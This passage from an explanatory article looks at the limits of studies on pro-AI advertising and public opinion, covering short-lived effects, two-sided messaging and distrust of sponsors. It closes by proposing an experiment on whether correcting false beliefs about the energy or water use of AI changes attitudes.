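All of these studies measured opinions within minutes of a single message. Research on political advertising generally finds that effects shrink within days or weeks, and Brodeur and colleagues leave the question of how long their own effects last to future work. Repetition might offset some of this decline, since people see a real commercial many times. But they can also ignore it, while people in experiments have agreed to read the text, and researchers often exclude those who don't.

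Outside a survey, people hear both sides. An Ohio resident who sees an ad about protecting communities may read about a neighbor's electricity bill the same day. None of the experiments showed people both the positive and the negative text. If the effects in the *Science Communication* experiment added up, someone who read both articles would end up more negative about AI than someone who read neither. But the effects may not add up, because people who hear both sides of an argument often return to their earlier opinion.

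Distrust of the sponsor could weaken industry advertising further. Brodeur and colleagues found that citing a scientist rather than a journalist in a text made almost no difference, but they did not test an AI company as the source. Since most Americans have little confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, an ad from Meta might be less persuasive than the same words from a scientist. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for messages through groups with names like Build American AI, though people who learn who paid may trust the message even less.

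Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor Klesel and Messer tested whether correcting a false belief about energy or water use changes attitudes to AI. The Rainey Center claimed to have corrected such a belief, but it asked people to describe their own change of mind, and it grouped voters who were unsure about water use with those who held a negative belief about it.

In a proper test, researchers would first ask people how much energy or water they think a chatbot reply uses. They would then give a random half of them an accurate figure with a familiar comparison, and ask everyone's opinion of AI in general, that day and again a few weeks later. If people accepted the new figure but disliked AI as much as before, the false belief was probably not an important reason for their dislike.
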